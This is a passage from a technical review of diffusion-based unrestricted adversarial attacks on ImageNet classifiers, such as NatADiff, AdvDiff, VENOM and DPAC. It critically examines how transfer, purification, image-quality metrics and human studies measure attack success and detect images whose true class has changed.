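Purification is the better test because it cut AutoAttack's success rate to 23.5%. It also cut NatADiff's success rate from 99.3% to 71.3% in the untargeted version and from 96.9% to 56.3% in the targeted one. At least 28% of the untargeted pictures and 40% of the targeted ones must therefore have depended on detail that purification removes. NatADiff adds visible features, but many of its successes on the surrogate also depend on a hidden pattern.

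Purification also causes errors. PGD's images fooled the eight other classifiers 7.3% of the time before purification and 22.4% afterwards, so the defence had damaged photographs that those classifiers would otherwise have recognised. Averaged over all nine classifiers, untargeted NatADiff still succeeded 60.5% of the time after purification, only slightly more often than the recolouring attack NCF (58.2%) and ACA (57.3%).

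### Transfer when the true class has changed

A picture that has really become a tennis ball would pass all these tests. The transfer and survival tests can rule out a fragile pattern made for one classifier as the whole cause. They can't distinguish a shortcut that classifiers share from a change in the picture's true class, or from damage so severe that nothing can recognise the picture.

Targeted NatADiff with ViT-H as the surrogate had the highest mean success rate in the comparison, 73.2%, but its FID was worse than with ResNet-50 (88.0 against 66.5). Collins and colleagues found visible artefacts in the ViT-H images and say these inflate the success rate.

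The NatADiff paper also plots ResNet-50's internal features for twelve pairs of classes. NatADiff's pictures form clusters between the real photographs of the two classes, which the paper cites as support for its claim that the method steers towards the boundary between classes. But these features come from the same classifier whose gradients guided the sampling, so hidden pixel changes could also have moved the pictures there.

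ViT-H failed least of the classifiers, which suggests that changed classes don't explain most of the transfer. If they did, ViT-H should "fail" about as often as the others, since it can recognise a tennis ball too. Targeted NatADiff beat targeted plain guidance by 24.4 points on ResNet-152, a close relative of the surrogate, but by only 11.0 points on ViT-H. With similar targets, the leads were 27.8 and 15.6 points. Unless ViT-H is unusually bad at recognising the target classes, changed classes can explain at most about half of NatADiff's lead on ResNet-152. The rest probably comes from weaknesses that related networks share.

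The lead on ViT-H could still come largely from images whose visible class has changed. That is unlikely for lemons and tennis balls, since participants in a user study limited to easily recognised classes saw the intended class 91% of the time. The study is less reassuring about similarity targeting between dog breeds, where the target differs from the intended class in the kind of detail that NatADiff adds.

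## How naturalness is kept and scored

Steering can push a sample so far from what the diffusion model normally generates that the finished picture has noisy textures or broken shapes. Time-travel sampling repairs some of this damage by repeating steps. Other methods try to prevent it, most simply by steering late. Dai and colleagues apply AdvDiff's guidance only in the last fifth of the steps on ImageNet and in the last half on handwritten digits. Steering late protects the layout but adds little except hidden patterns.

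### Switching the guidance off

*VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) generates an image from a text prompt and checks it after each denoising step. Once the classifier outputs the target class, VENOM switches the guidance off and lets ordinary denoising continue. If denoising then undoes the attack, the guidance comes back on, and after two failed runs it stays on. The guidance also follows a running average of the gradients.

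FID was 36.1 without either device. The running average alone lowered it to 32.5, the switch alone to 15.1 and the two together to 14.5, while success on ResNet-50 stayed at about 99%. But Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured FID against images generated without adversarial guidance, so any method that uses less of it should score better. The switch also responds to the classifier's output rather than image quality. If the lemon becomes a real tennis ball, the adversarial guidance stops, and only the prompt can pull the image back towards a lemon.

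VENOM's pictures fooled Inception-v3 50.4% of the time and a ViT 35.0% of the time, but much of this may not be due to steering. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues dropped more than half of ImageNet's class names because ResNet-50 didn't recognise the pictures Stable Diffusion generated for them. ResNet-50 misclassified 60% of the unsteered pictures for all 1,000 names, and still misclassified 28% for the 466 that were kept. These figures fit the high baseline estimated above for NatADiff.

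### Removing the part of the gradient that changes the density

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, change the direction of each push. A small move along the score $s$, or against it, changes the noisy picture's probability density, while a small move at right angles to it does not. DPAC therefore keeps only the part of the adversarial gradient $w$ that is at right angles to the score:

$$u=w-\frac{\langle w,s\rangle}{\langle s,s\rangle}\,s,\qquad x_{t-1}=x^{\text{clean}}_{t-1}+\eta\,\frac{u}{\|u\|}.$$

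Here $x^{\text{clean}}_{t-1}$ is the result of the ordinary denoising step and $\eta$ is the guidance scale. If $w=(3,4)$ and $s=(0,2)$, the formula subtracts $(0,4)$ from $w$ and leaves $(3,0)$. The diffusion model computes the score with the intended class, lemon, as its label, so the density describes pictures of lemons. This should also help keep the image in its intended class.

The argument for the projection treats steering as an extra force $u_t$ on the denoising process. Girsanov's theorem, a result from probability theory, gives the divergence between the steered process $\mathcal P^u$ and the unsteered process $\mathcal P^0$ as half the expected total of the squared force:

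$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal P^u\,\|\,\mathcal P^0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

This also limits how far the finished pictures can diverge and, under further assumptions, how large FID can become. Lee and colleagues then look for the weakest force that raises the target class's score by a given amount without changing the density. This force is a projection of the gradient, and their formula approximates it with little computation.

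The sideways push is the weakest force for a given gain only under the condition "without changing the density". Without that condition, the weakest is the raw gradient, because no other direction raises the classifier's score faster. In the example, a push of length 1 along $(3,4)$ gains 5, whereas a sideways push of the same length gains 3 and needs about 2.8 times the energy to gain 5. The case for DPAC therefore depends on a separate claim that moves along the score cause most of the loss of naturalness. Lee and colleagues support this claim with an error bound, but they don't intend the bound to be numerically tight. They also acknowledge that the divergence formula no longer applies directly once DPAC rescales every push to a fixed length.

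The DPAC paper compares DPAC with its own version of AdvDiff on 1,300 images from 100 ImageNet classes. Energy is the squared size of the guidance pushes, added up over the sampling steps.

| Scale $\eta$ | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | AdvDiff energy | DPAC success | DPAC FID | DPAC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.4 | 10 | 50.1% | 35.7 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 35.0 | 40 | 97.9% | 34.6 | 13.5 |
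| 2 | 100% | 34.7 | 160 | 100% | 33.9 | 54 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.9 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 35.1 | 338 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.4 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 44.9 | 1,350 |

The gain is only 0.8 points when each method uses its best scale, though it is much larger at $\eta=10$. The energies also suggest that the projection isn't the main reason for the larger gap. DPAC's energy is 33.8% of AdvDiff's at every scale tested, exactly the ratio expected if DPAC's 40 pushes rose evenly from zero to full strength while AdvDiff's stayed at full strength. The two methods apparently followed different schedules, although Lee and colleagues present the comparison as isolating the direction of the push.

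Most of the gain disappears when the energies are similar. AdvDiff has an FID of 39.9 at an energy of 1,000, and DPAC has 44.9 at 1,350. At low energies, AdvDiff has an FID of 35.4 at 10 and DPAC has 34.6 at 13.5, with success rates of 97.1% and 97.9%. The projection may help a little, but the collapse it seems to prevent at $\eta=10$ probably happens mostly because AdvDiff is guided more strongly there.

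### What each score compares

FID compares two whole sets of pictures. Inception-v3, which is itself an ImageNet classifier, turns every picture into a list of features. The program then computes the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the features in each set:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1+C_2-2(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, this would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The formula does not use labels.

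The Inception Score (IS) uses only generated pictures. It is high when Inception-v3 classifies each picture confidently and the set as a whole covers many classes. With two classes, it ranges from 1 to 2. A confident wrong answer raises the score as much as a confident right one, while an attack that leaves Inception-v3 unsure lowers it. This fits Dai and colleagues' finding that the score depends heavily on how well an attack transfers.

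Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of the real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. The distances between neighbouring pictures in feature space determine each range.

LPIPS and SSIM compare each picture with a reference, which can be the unsteered picture from the same noise if there is no original photograph. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of unrestricted attacks, tested 15 scores of this kind against people's ratings of how real the pictures looked. None tracked the ratings reliably across all six attacks. Nearly all correlated moderately for one attack, but for others the correlations were close to zero and some were negative.

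No-reference scores are computed from a picture without comparing it to another. BRISQUE and NIQE use statistics of local brightness typical of natural photographs, and TReS is a network that predicts people's quality ratings. These scores can rank pictures differently. In tests by Collins and colleagues, real photographs had a BRISQUE of 18.1, pictures from plain guidance 11.9, and pictures from targeted NatADiff 12.3. Lower is better, so the generated pictures scored better than the photographs. On TReS, where higher is better, the photographs scored best at 88.6, against 81.8 for plain guidance and 76.0 for targeted NatADiff.

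### AdvDiff's scores and those of other papers

Dai and colleagues report most of these scores for the same attacks. Lower is better for FID, LPIPS and BRISQUE, and higher is better for the rest.

| Method | FID | IS | Precision | Recall | LPIPS | SSIM | BRISQUE | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN, unsteered | 19.3 | 250.3 | 0.95 | 0.21 | – | – | – | – |
| GAN attack (BigGAN) | 25.4 | 129.4 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 19.4 | 80.3 |
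| Latent diffusion, unsteered | 12.3 | 385.5 | 0.94 | 0.73 | – | – | – | – |
| AdvDiff | 16.2 | 343.8 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 18.1 | 82.1 |
| DiffAttack | 20.5 | 264.3 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 67.8 |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 22.8 | 220.8 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 16.2 | 76.8 |
| AdvDiffuser | 26.8 | 206.8 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 18.9 | 75.6 |
| AutoAttack | 26.5 | – | – | – | 0.72 | 0.21 | 34.4 | 69.8 |

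AdvDiff scores best of the attacks on almost every metric. But it raises FID by about 31% over its unsteered generator, and the GAN attack raises FID by about the same percentage over BigGAN. Judged by FID, then, AdvDiff beats the GAN attack because it starts with a better generator, not because it damages the images less. The Inception Score supports AdvDiff's design more clearly, since it falls by about 10% with AdvDiff and 48% with the GAN attack.

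The metrics don't always rank the other attacks in the same order. DiffAttack scores better than AdvDiffuser on LPIPS but worse on SSIM, while untargeted AdvDiff has the best BRISQUE despite a middling FID. AutoAttack's SSIM of 0.21 is hard to believe, because the attack could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255. The scoring program may have compared those images with the wrong originals.

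FID figures vary far more between papers than between the attacks in this table. AdvDiff scores 16.2 here, 34.3 in tests by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, 34.7 at best in those by Lee and colleagues, and 48.9 in those by Collins and colleagues. Each group used its own implementation, and their generators and comparison images also differed.

FID and Inception Score also depend on the number of pictures. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) shows that both scores are biased when the set is finite, and that the size of the bias depends on the generator. One generator can therefore beat another merely because its bias is smaller. With the same listed settings, NatADiff's FID rose from 66.5 for 2,000 pictures to 201.1 for 150 and 242.4 for 50. The set of real photographs in the same paper scored 58.0, worse than the 48.9 for plain guidance,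 so a better FID doesn't always mean more natural pictures.

Even the program that resizes the pictures can affect FID. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes tests in which small differences between image-processing libraries led to vastly different FIDs. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred image generators and found that retraining with a new random seed moved FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did. They recommend treating gaps below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Comparisons between attacks that share one trained generator avoid the variation from retraining, but they often use only one or two thousand pictures. DPAC's FID advantage at the best scale was 2.2%, measured with 1,300 pictures.

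Changing the comparison set can reverse a ranking. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues compared steered pictures with unsteered ones and gave AdvDiffuser an FID of 21.3 and AdvDiff 34.3, whereas Dai and colleagues found the opposite order. But Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' version of AdvDiffuser fooled ResNet-50 in only 31.4% of cases, barely more than the 28% error rate without steering, while AdvDiff succeeded in 98.8%. FID uses a classifier's features, so a successful attack can raise it even when the pictures change little. AdvDiff changed the individual pictures less than AdvDiffuser did, as measured by LPIPS (0.076 against 0.161).

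### Recall as a sign of flipped classes

For the GAN attacks, Dai and colleagues took a rise in recall as a sign of flipped pictures and a fall in precision as a sign of poor quality. For BigGAN, recall rose from 0.21 to 0.35 and precision fell from 0.95 to 0.81. But AdvDiff's recall also rose, from 0.73 to 0.75, the same as AdvDiffuser's. Either AdvDiff flips some classes too, or a small rise in recall has another cause.

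Recall is computed without labels, so a flip doesn't affect it directly. If some lemons become tennis balls, recall rises only when the new tennis balls cover real photographs that the generator had missed. Distortion can also raise recall. The calculation gives each generated picture a range that extends to its nearest generated neighbours, so a distorted picture far from the others gets a very large range, which may include many real photographs. *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that nearest-neighbour scores overestimate the distribution around outliers in this way.

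The other columns give Dai and colleagues a better argument. The GAN attack's pictures differ greatly from the unsteered ones (an LPIPS of 0.50), but their TReS of 80.3 is close to AdvDiff's. When a picture is good but differs greatly from its unsteered partner, its content has probably changed. These scores don't show whether the class changed too, because a lemon on a different table would give the same result.

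### Closeness to real test errors

Collins and colleagues also computed FID against ImageNet-A, the collection of real photographs that classifiers get wrong. They read a low value as a sign that an attack's pictures resemble natural test errors. These are their results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Pictures | IS | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source photographs | 55.0 | 58.0 | 94.7 |
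| NCF | 30.4 | 69.7 | 85.5 |
| DiffAttack | 26.8 | 64.1 | 76.8 |
| ACA | 23.9 | 65.0 | 77.9 |
| Plain guidance, random targets | 38.3 | 48.9 | 92.4 |
| Plain guidance, similar targets | 38.5 | 50.2 | 92.7 |
| NatADiff, random targets | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| NatADiff, similar targets | 43.2 | 51.4 | 95.9 |

With random targets, NatADiff is much closer to ImageNet-A than plain guidance is. With similar targets, it is slightly further away than plain guidance but transfers best. Collins and colleagues explain that natural errors often blend features of unrelated classes, which only random targets imitate. That is plausible, but DiffAttack scores as well as NatADiff without deliberately adding features of any other class.

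The source photographs for NCF, DiffAttack and ACA have a value of 94.7, one of the highest in the table, and the attacks lowered it by 9 to 18 points. This contradicts the paper's explanation that the values for these attacks are low because the source photographs already had a low value.

A simpler explanation is that this score partly measures how much a picture confuses Inception-v3. The photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen because they fool a similar classifier, so their Inception-v3 features are probably far from typical of any class. An attack that makes a picture's features ambiguous also moves them away from those typical of any class, whether it adds a snowbank, a hidden pattern or visible damage. The three sets closest to ImageNet-A also have the three lowest Inception Scores, which fits this explanation. A target class similar to the original would have less effect, because a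 picture between two dog breeds still has the features of a typical dog.

This explanation doesn't cover every result. Targeted NatADiff against ViT-H had an even lower Inception Score, 15.3, but its FID to ImageNet-A was 93.5. Those pictures had visible artefacts, and severe damage may make them less like photographs of any kind. Blurred and noisy versions of the source photographs would be a useful control. If they also moved closer to ImageNet-A, the FID couldn't count as evidence of shared shortcuts.

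### Flawless pictures of the wrong class

The DPAC test shows what the quality scores can miss. Lee and colleagues generated 13 pictures for each of the first 100 ImageNet classes and steered each picture towards the next class in the list, so a cock, for instance, had hen as its target. If every picture turned into a flawless example of its target, the set would contain 13 pictures of each class from 2 to 101 instead of 1 to 100. Its FID against photographs of the first 100 classes would hardly change, and its precision and Inception Score could be excellent. The attack success rate would be 100%, even though the classifier had labelled every picture correctly. LPIPS and SSIM would show a large change, but they would also show one if the picture still contained a cock and only the background were different.

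*On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) found the same weakness in an experiment that reassigned the conditions the pictures were supposed to meet, such as an object's position, without changing the pictures. FID stayed constant however badly the pictures matched their conditions.

The scores can even improve as pictures lose their intended class. When Collins and colleagues raised NatADiff's boundary guidance $\mu$ from 0 to 0.5, the Inception Score rose from 26.1 to 32.0 and FID to ordinary photographs fell from 67.7 to 61.7. At the larger values of $\mu$, they found dual-class and flipped-class images. This is to be expected, because a clean tennis ball is easier to generate well than a lemon with features of a tennis ball.

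Some scores do take the label into account. *Evaluation Metrics for Conditional Image Generation* (2020) proposes a within-class FID, which would compare pictures generated as cocks only with photographs of cocks. This would detect the complete flip in the example. But it needs many pictures of every class, and a hidden pattern that fools Inception-v3 could raise the score just as a real change of class would.

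The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its text, but it may barely drop when many of the pictures are invalid. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues judged nearly half of the pictures from AdvDiffuser and SD-NAE to be invalid, yet the average CLIP scores were 0.877 for AdvDiffuser and 0.848 for SD-NAE, against 0.879 for VENOM.

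## How an image comes to show a different class

Even before any steering begins, a prompt can produce an image of the wrong class. Many ImageNet class names have more than one meaning. *Fake it till you make it* (2022), a paper on training classifiers with generated images, reports that Stable Diffusion sometimes drew a car model called "green mamba" instead of the snake. Extra words can also cause errors, as when adding "shed" to the prompt for "boathouse" produced sheds that weren't on the water.

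*Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) distinguishes such errors from pictures that show the right object in an unusual style. Only the wrong object changes the true class, but a classifier may also misclassify the right object when the style is unusual. Researchers who use a classifier to check the generator will therefore probably overestimate how often it draws the wrong object.

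### How often an unsteered generator misses its class

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) found that 3.95% of 2,000 pictures generated from 200 class labels did not show the requested class, the lowest measured rate. In 1.45% of the 2,000 pictures, the object came from a different family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. Porcupine was the only class the generator consistently got wrong.

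Rates based on a classifier's output are much higher. In *Diversity and Diffusion* (2023), an ImageNet classifier got 31.5% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 wrong, compared with 19.2% of real photographs. NatADiff uses the same generator, and the prompts were ImageNet's own class descriptions. Rewording the ambiguous prompts lowered the figure to 27.8%, so ambiguity accounted for about 3.7 points, close to the 3.95% above, although the two experiments measured different things. The rest of the gap could come from unfamiliar styles or from objects that the generator can't draw. Both error rates on generated pictures fit the estimate above that classifiers get roughly a quarter to a third of such pictures wrong without steering.

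The errors cluster in particular classes. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) reports an early test on 861 ImageNet classes, in which ViT-H recognised an average of 4.16 out of 10 pictures per class, with a standard deviation of 3.74. If every picture had had the same 41.6% chance of being recognised, the standard deviation would have been about 1.6, so ViT-H must have recognised almost all the pictures in some classes and hardly any in others.

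Choosing a better name or prompt helps for only some classes. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a search for prompts that would make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw pictures ViT-B could recognise. The search succeeded for 666 of the 1,000 classes.

Researchers can drop the unreliable classes, as Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues did for VENOM, or start only from pictures that the classifier labels as expected, as in *SD-NAE*. Either filter removes many of the prompt errors but cannot prevent the class from changing during steering.

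### When steering replaces the object or adds another

Dai and colleagues expected diffusion attacks to replace the object only rarely, partly because the denoiser removes much of the noise that the classifier's gradient adds. This is a good argument about noise-like patterns, but a well-drawn tennis-ball seam isn't noise, so the denoiser may keep or even complete it.

NatADiff's boundary guidance makes this risk easy to see, because a single number, $\mu$, sets the strength of the prompt that names both classes. At $\mu=0.5$ this joint prompt has as much weight as the prompt for the intended class, compared with a quarter as much at the usual 0.2. Collins and colleagues generated targeted pictures at six values of $\mu$, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

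| $\mu$ | Success, mean of nine classifiers | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-H | Inception Score | FID to ordinary photographs | FID to ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 95.2% | 32.6% | 26.1 | 67.7 | 78.9 |
| 0.1 | 53.4% | 95.4% | 33.8% | 26.6 | 63.6 | 78.1 |
| 0.2 | 56.8% | 96.9% | 36.8% | 26.0 | 66.5 | 77.3 |
| 0.3 | 60.1% | 97.4% | 42.6% | 27.6 | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| 0.4 | 65.1% | 98.5% | 49.3% | 28.9 | 63.4 | 80.2 |
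| 0.5 | 69.5% | 98.5% | 53.7% | 32.0 | 61.7 | 80.1 |

When Collins and colleagues kept the starting noise fixed and raised $\mu$, some pictures came to show objects of both classes (dual-class images), and in others the target completely replaced the intended object (flipped-class images). This fault improves the usual scores (success rate, Inception Score and FID to ordinary photographs), by which $\mu=0.5$ is the best setting.

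In a smaller experiment with 50 pictures per setting, strengthening the classifier's gradient by raising the guidance scale $s$ from 20 to 200 roughly doubled the mean success rate, from 33.6% to 66.9%. It also worsened FID to ordinary photographs, from 233.5 to 319.0. A rise in FID can therefore be a sign that the classifier's gradient is damaging the pictures, but FID improves when boundary guidance changes what they show.

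The success rates give a rough idea of how many pictures changed class. Between $\mu=0$ and $\mu=0.2$, the number of pictures recognised by each of the eight other classifiers fell by 5% to 14%, and it fell less for every transformer than for any convolutional network. Between 0.2 and 0.5, it fell by a similar share for all eight, 27% to 32%. Images that had changed class would produce this pattern, because no accurate classifier would still assign them to the intended class. Perhaps a quarter of the pictures lost their intended class or gained a second object between those two settings. However, added features that mislead all the classifiers equally would produce the same figures, and Collins and colleagues say the target class appeared only occasionally at larger values of $\mu$.

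They settled on 0.2 because FID to ImageNet-A was lowest there and because they found no dual-class or flipped-class images when they inspected the pictures. The first reason is weak, since FID at 0.3 was only 0.5 higher, so the choice rests mainly on the inspection. They also found that the best value seems to depend on the pair of classes, so a fixed 0.2 may still be too high for some pairs.

### Images that could show either class

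Steering can also stop partway, at a picture that people would find hard to classify. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed real photographs that leading classifiers seemed to get wrong. It judged 59.3% of one classifier's genuine errors to be minor, such as labelling a kuvasz as a Great Pyrenees (both are large white dogs). Some were so subtle that even trained experts might disagree. An attack that steers a kuvasz towards Great Pyrenees can easily end with a dog that is hard to assign to either breed, so the oracle has no clear answer.

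Sometimes the setting alone decides the class. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compares two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, the background suggests body paint at a festival, and in the other, sunscreen at the beach. An attack that turned the festival into a beach would change the true class without changing the cream. A mask like AdvDiffuser's, which protects only the object, wouldn't prevent this.

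A badly damaged picture may have no true class. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) separates this problem from a change of class. Human assessors first judge whether a misclassified picture is a valid input, and preserved labels are counted only among the valid ones.

### When ImageNet's own labels overlap

For some pairs of classes, even a perfect picture has no single correct label. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook", and for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet, the dictionary behind the class list, defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the photographs in that class show ordinary sunglasses. In the paper's test, OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, assigned 44.6% of the training photographs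 labelled "laptop" to "notebook" and only 35.8% to "laptop".

NatADiff's similarity targeting is especially prone to this problem because it selects target classes with similar names, which makes pairs like these likely. A laptop labeled as a notebook then counts as a successful attack, even though the classifier made no mistake.

Other classes contain things that their names don't suggest. OpenCLIP identified 23.8% of the training photographs labelled "tiger cat" as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues trust this as an estimate of how many really are tigers. A classifier that labels a generated tiger "tiger cat" may therefore just be reproducing the labels in its training data. "Tiger cat" is among the classifiers' outputs in Collins and colleagues' example of a tiger steered towards toilet paper. *Diversity and Diffusion* gives the example of "whiskey jug", which in ImageNet means a clay jar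 with a distinctive label. If a generator draws some other jug, the image matches the prompt, but the classifier may not have learned to recognise it.

Many photographs also contain objects from several classes. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a desk. An object from one class can also be part of an object from another, such as a car wheel on a sports car. Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs and found that 33.3% should have more than one label. About 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

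The 33.3% is higher than earlier estimates, which ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%, partly because the annotators at first tried to label every visible object. They were trained but not experts on animal species, and they are still checking their work. Earlier corrections also conflict. Kisel and colleagues found that 57.2% of the validation photographs had been reviewed by more than one study, but that the studies disagreed about roughly two in five of these.

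Annotators who judge one label at a time have similar trouble. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs.

A dual-class image therefore resembles many ordinary ImageNet photographs. If it shows both a lemon and a tennis ball, Volkov and colleagues' scoring method would count either answer as correct, but the attack success rate counts "tennis ball" as a classifier failure.

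### Why better classifiers have more invalid failures

Even if only a few generated pictures show a different class, they can make up most of the apparent failures. Suppose a generator draws 1,000 pictures for class A, but 20 of them show class B. The classifier correctly labels 19 of those 20 as B and wrongly labels 5 of the 980 that show A as B. The researcher sees 24 apparent failures, but the classifier is right in 19 of them, or 79%.

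Now suppose a weaker classifier makes the error on 100 of the 980 real A pictures. There are 119 apparent failures, and only 16% of them are invalid. The generator is no better than before. In general, if a share $q$ of the pictures really show B, and the classifier labels a share $r$ of those and a share $e$ of the real A pictures as B, then

$$\text{invalid share}=\frac{qr}{qr+(1-q)e}.$$

As the classifier improves, $e$ approaches zero and the invalid share approaches 100%. The failures are therefore trustworthy only if the rate of changed pictures is low compared with the classifier's own error rate.

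Studies of real systems show the same effect. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites a study by Riccio and Tonella in which people judged artificial inputs that had caused failures. The inputs were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was good.

Vasudevan and colleagues found something similar in real photographs. They examined a transformer with 3 billion parameters that scored 96.3% on a version of ImageNet with several accepted labels per photograph. It made 676 apparent errors, but a panel of five reviewers decided that in 298 of them (44%) the prediction was correct or debatable, or the official label was faulty. For a second, more accurate classifier, the panel reached one of these conclusions on 92 of 198 predictions that nobody had reviewed before.

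In their figures, a larger share of apparent errors disappeared for the large transformer than for ResNet-50, a weaker classifier. ResNet-50's error rate fell from 24.0% with one official label per photograph to 15.2% with all the accepted labels, so about 37% of its apparent errors disappeared. The transformer's rate fell from 10.5% to 2.2%, a reduction of 79%. These figures overstate the difference, because the panel had reviewed the transformer's answers and not ResNet-50's, and because the extra labels cover only 20,000 of the 50,000 photographs. The difference is still in the direction expected from the invented example.

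ImageNet-A has probably inherited the problem. Its photographs were selected because a classifier got them wrong, and a wrong label can make a correct answer look like an error. Volkov and colleagues examined photographs for which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the corrected label in 2.57% of cases on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and with the official label in 14.8% of cases on ImageNet-A, the largest increase among the six related datasets they tested. They estimate that at least 433 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A have wrong labels. The estimate assumes that the two models are as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ordinary photographs, which is doubtful for a collection of hard cases. Still, some of the "natural errors" that NatADiff tries to imitate are probably correct answers.

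Hidden perturbations can lower the share of apparent failures that are invalid. Suppose the steering in the invented example also adds a pattern that makes the classifier label 950 of the 980 real A pictures as B. The same 19 pictures have changed class, but they are now only 2% of the 969 apparent failures, because the pattern causes the other 950.

This reassuring figure applies only to the classifier that the pattern fools. If the researcher tests the same 1,000 pictures on another accurate classifier that the pattern doesn't affect, and it mislabels only 5 of the real A pictures, the invalid share returns to 79%. Purification can have the same effect, because it removes the pattern but leaves the changed pictures as they are. Transfer and purification tests can therefore concentrate the invalid failures, even though they are meant to pick out the more meaningful ones.

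## How often people see a different class

In the invented example above, most of the apparent failures came from 20 pictures in 1,000 that had changed class. To find the real number, researchers have to show the pictures to people, as Dai and colleagues did for AdvDiff and Collins and colleagues did for NatADiff. In both studies, about nine in ten judgements favoured the intended class. Researchers in software testing have used a stricter rule. In their largest comparison, people accepted between 4% and 92% of the failure-causing diffusion pictures, depending on the task.

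### AdvDiff on handwritten digits

Dai and colleagues tested pictures based on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale digits from 0 to 9. They gave 20 participants 50 pictures from AdvDiff and 50 from the GAN attack, with five of each digit in each set, and asked them to pick out the flipped ones. Out of 1,000 judgements per method, participants marked AdvDiff's pictures as flipped 102 times (10.2%) and the GAN attack's 425 times (42.5%).

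The result is less precise than 1,000 judgements suggest, because all 20 people judged the same 50 digits. If the 102 marks came from about five pictures that everyone rejected, the 95% confidence interval for AdvDiff's flip rate is roughly 4% to 21%, while the interval for the GAN attack is 29% to 56%. The intervals don't overlap, so AdvDiff almost certainly flipped fewer digits than this version of the GAN attack. But about the same total would result if two people in 20 had doubts about every picture, and the published totals don't distinguish the two cases.

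The GAN attack did much better when its inventors, Song and colleagues, tested it on digits. People failed to see the intended digit in 11.2% to 13.4% of the pictures, close to AdvDiff's 10.2%. Song and colleagues attacked different classifiers and took the majority answer of five workers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a well-tuned GAN attack may preserve digits about as well as AdvDiff. AdvDiff could probably do better than 10.2% too, since Dai and colleagues chose their MNIST settings for a high success rate and say that weaker guidance gives better pictures but takes longer.

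Dai and colleagues do not mention showing participants any unsteered digits. People misread some ordinary handwriting, and a generator sometimes draws the wrong digit without any attack, so part of the 10.2% may not be caused by the steering. On the other hand, participants only had to spot flipped labels, so they may not have marked scribbles that no longer resembled any digit. The study also provides little evidence about ImageNet, where Dai and colleagues inferred the frequency of flips from precision and recall.

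### NatADiff on easily recognised classes

Collins and colleagues showed 22 participants 60 randomly selected NatADiff pictures made with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, some with random targets and some with similar targets. Participants said whether each picture contained the intended class, the target class or neither. They chose the intended class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%.

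Collins and colleagues add the last two figures together and compare the total, 9%, with AdvDiff's 10% on digits. Dai and colleagues asked only about flipped labels, so 7% may be the fairer comparison. Either way, the comparison is between ten digits and 148 kinds of object.

The uncertainty in the 9% figure depends on whether all the participants saw the same 60 pictures, which the description doesn't specify. If they did, 9% corresponds to five or six pictures, and the interval runs from about 4% to 18%. If everyone saw a different set, there were 1,320 pictures, and the interval is about 7.5% to 10.5%. The description also doesn't specify whether all the pictures had fooled the classifier, though with ResNet-50 nearly all of them would have.

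Participants couldn't answer "both". Someone who saw a lemon next to a tennis ball could truthfully choose the lemon, so the 91% may include images that show both classes. Offering two candidate classes also makes the task easier than naming the object. A person might call a lumpy yellow object a lemon when the alternatives are "tennis ball" and "neither", but call it a potato if asked to name it.

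Collins and colleagues limited the study to 148 classes they considered easy to recognise, because untrained people have trouble with categories such as dog breeds. By ImageNet's standard numbering, however, their list still includes 15 dog breeds, including the kuvasz, which is easily mistaken for a Great Pyrenees. Some of the 9% may therefore be participants' mistakes. The list also includes both classes called "crane", the bird and the machine. If the question gave only the class name, participants would have accepted a picture of the bird when the machine was intended.

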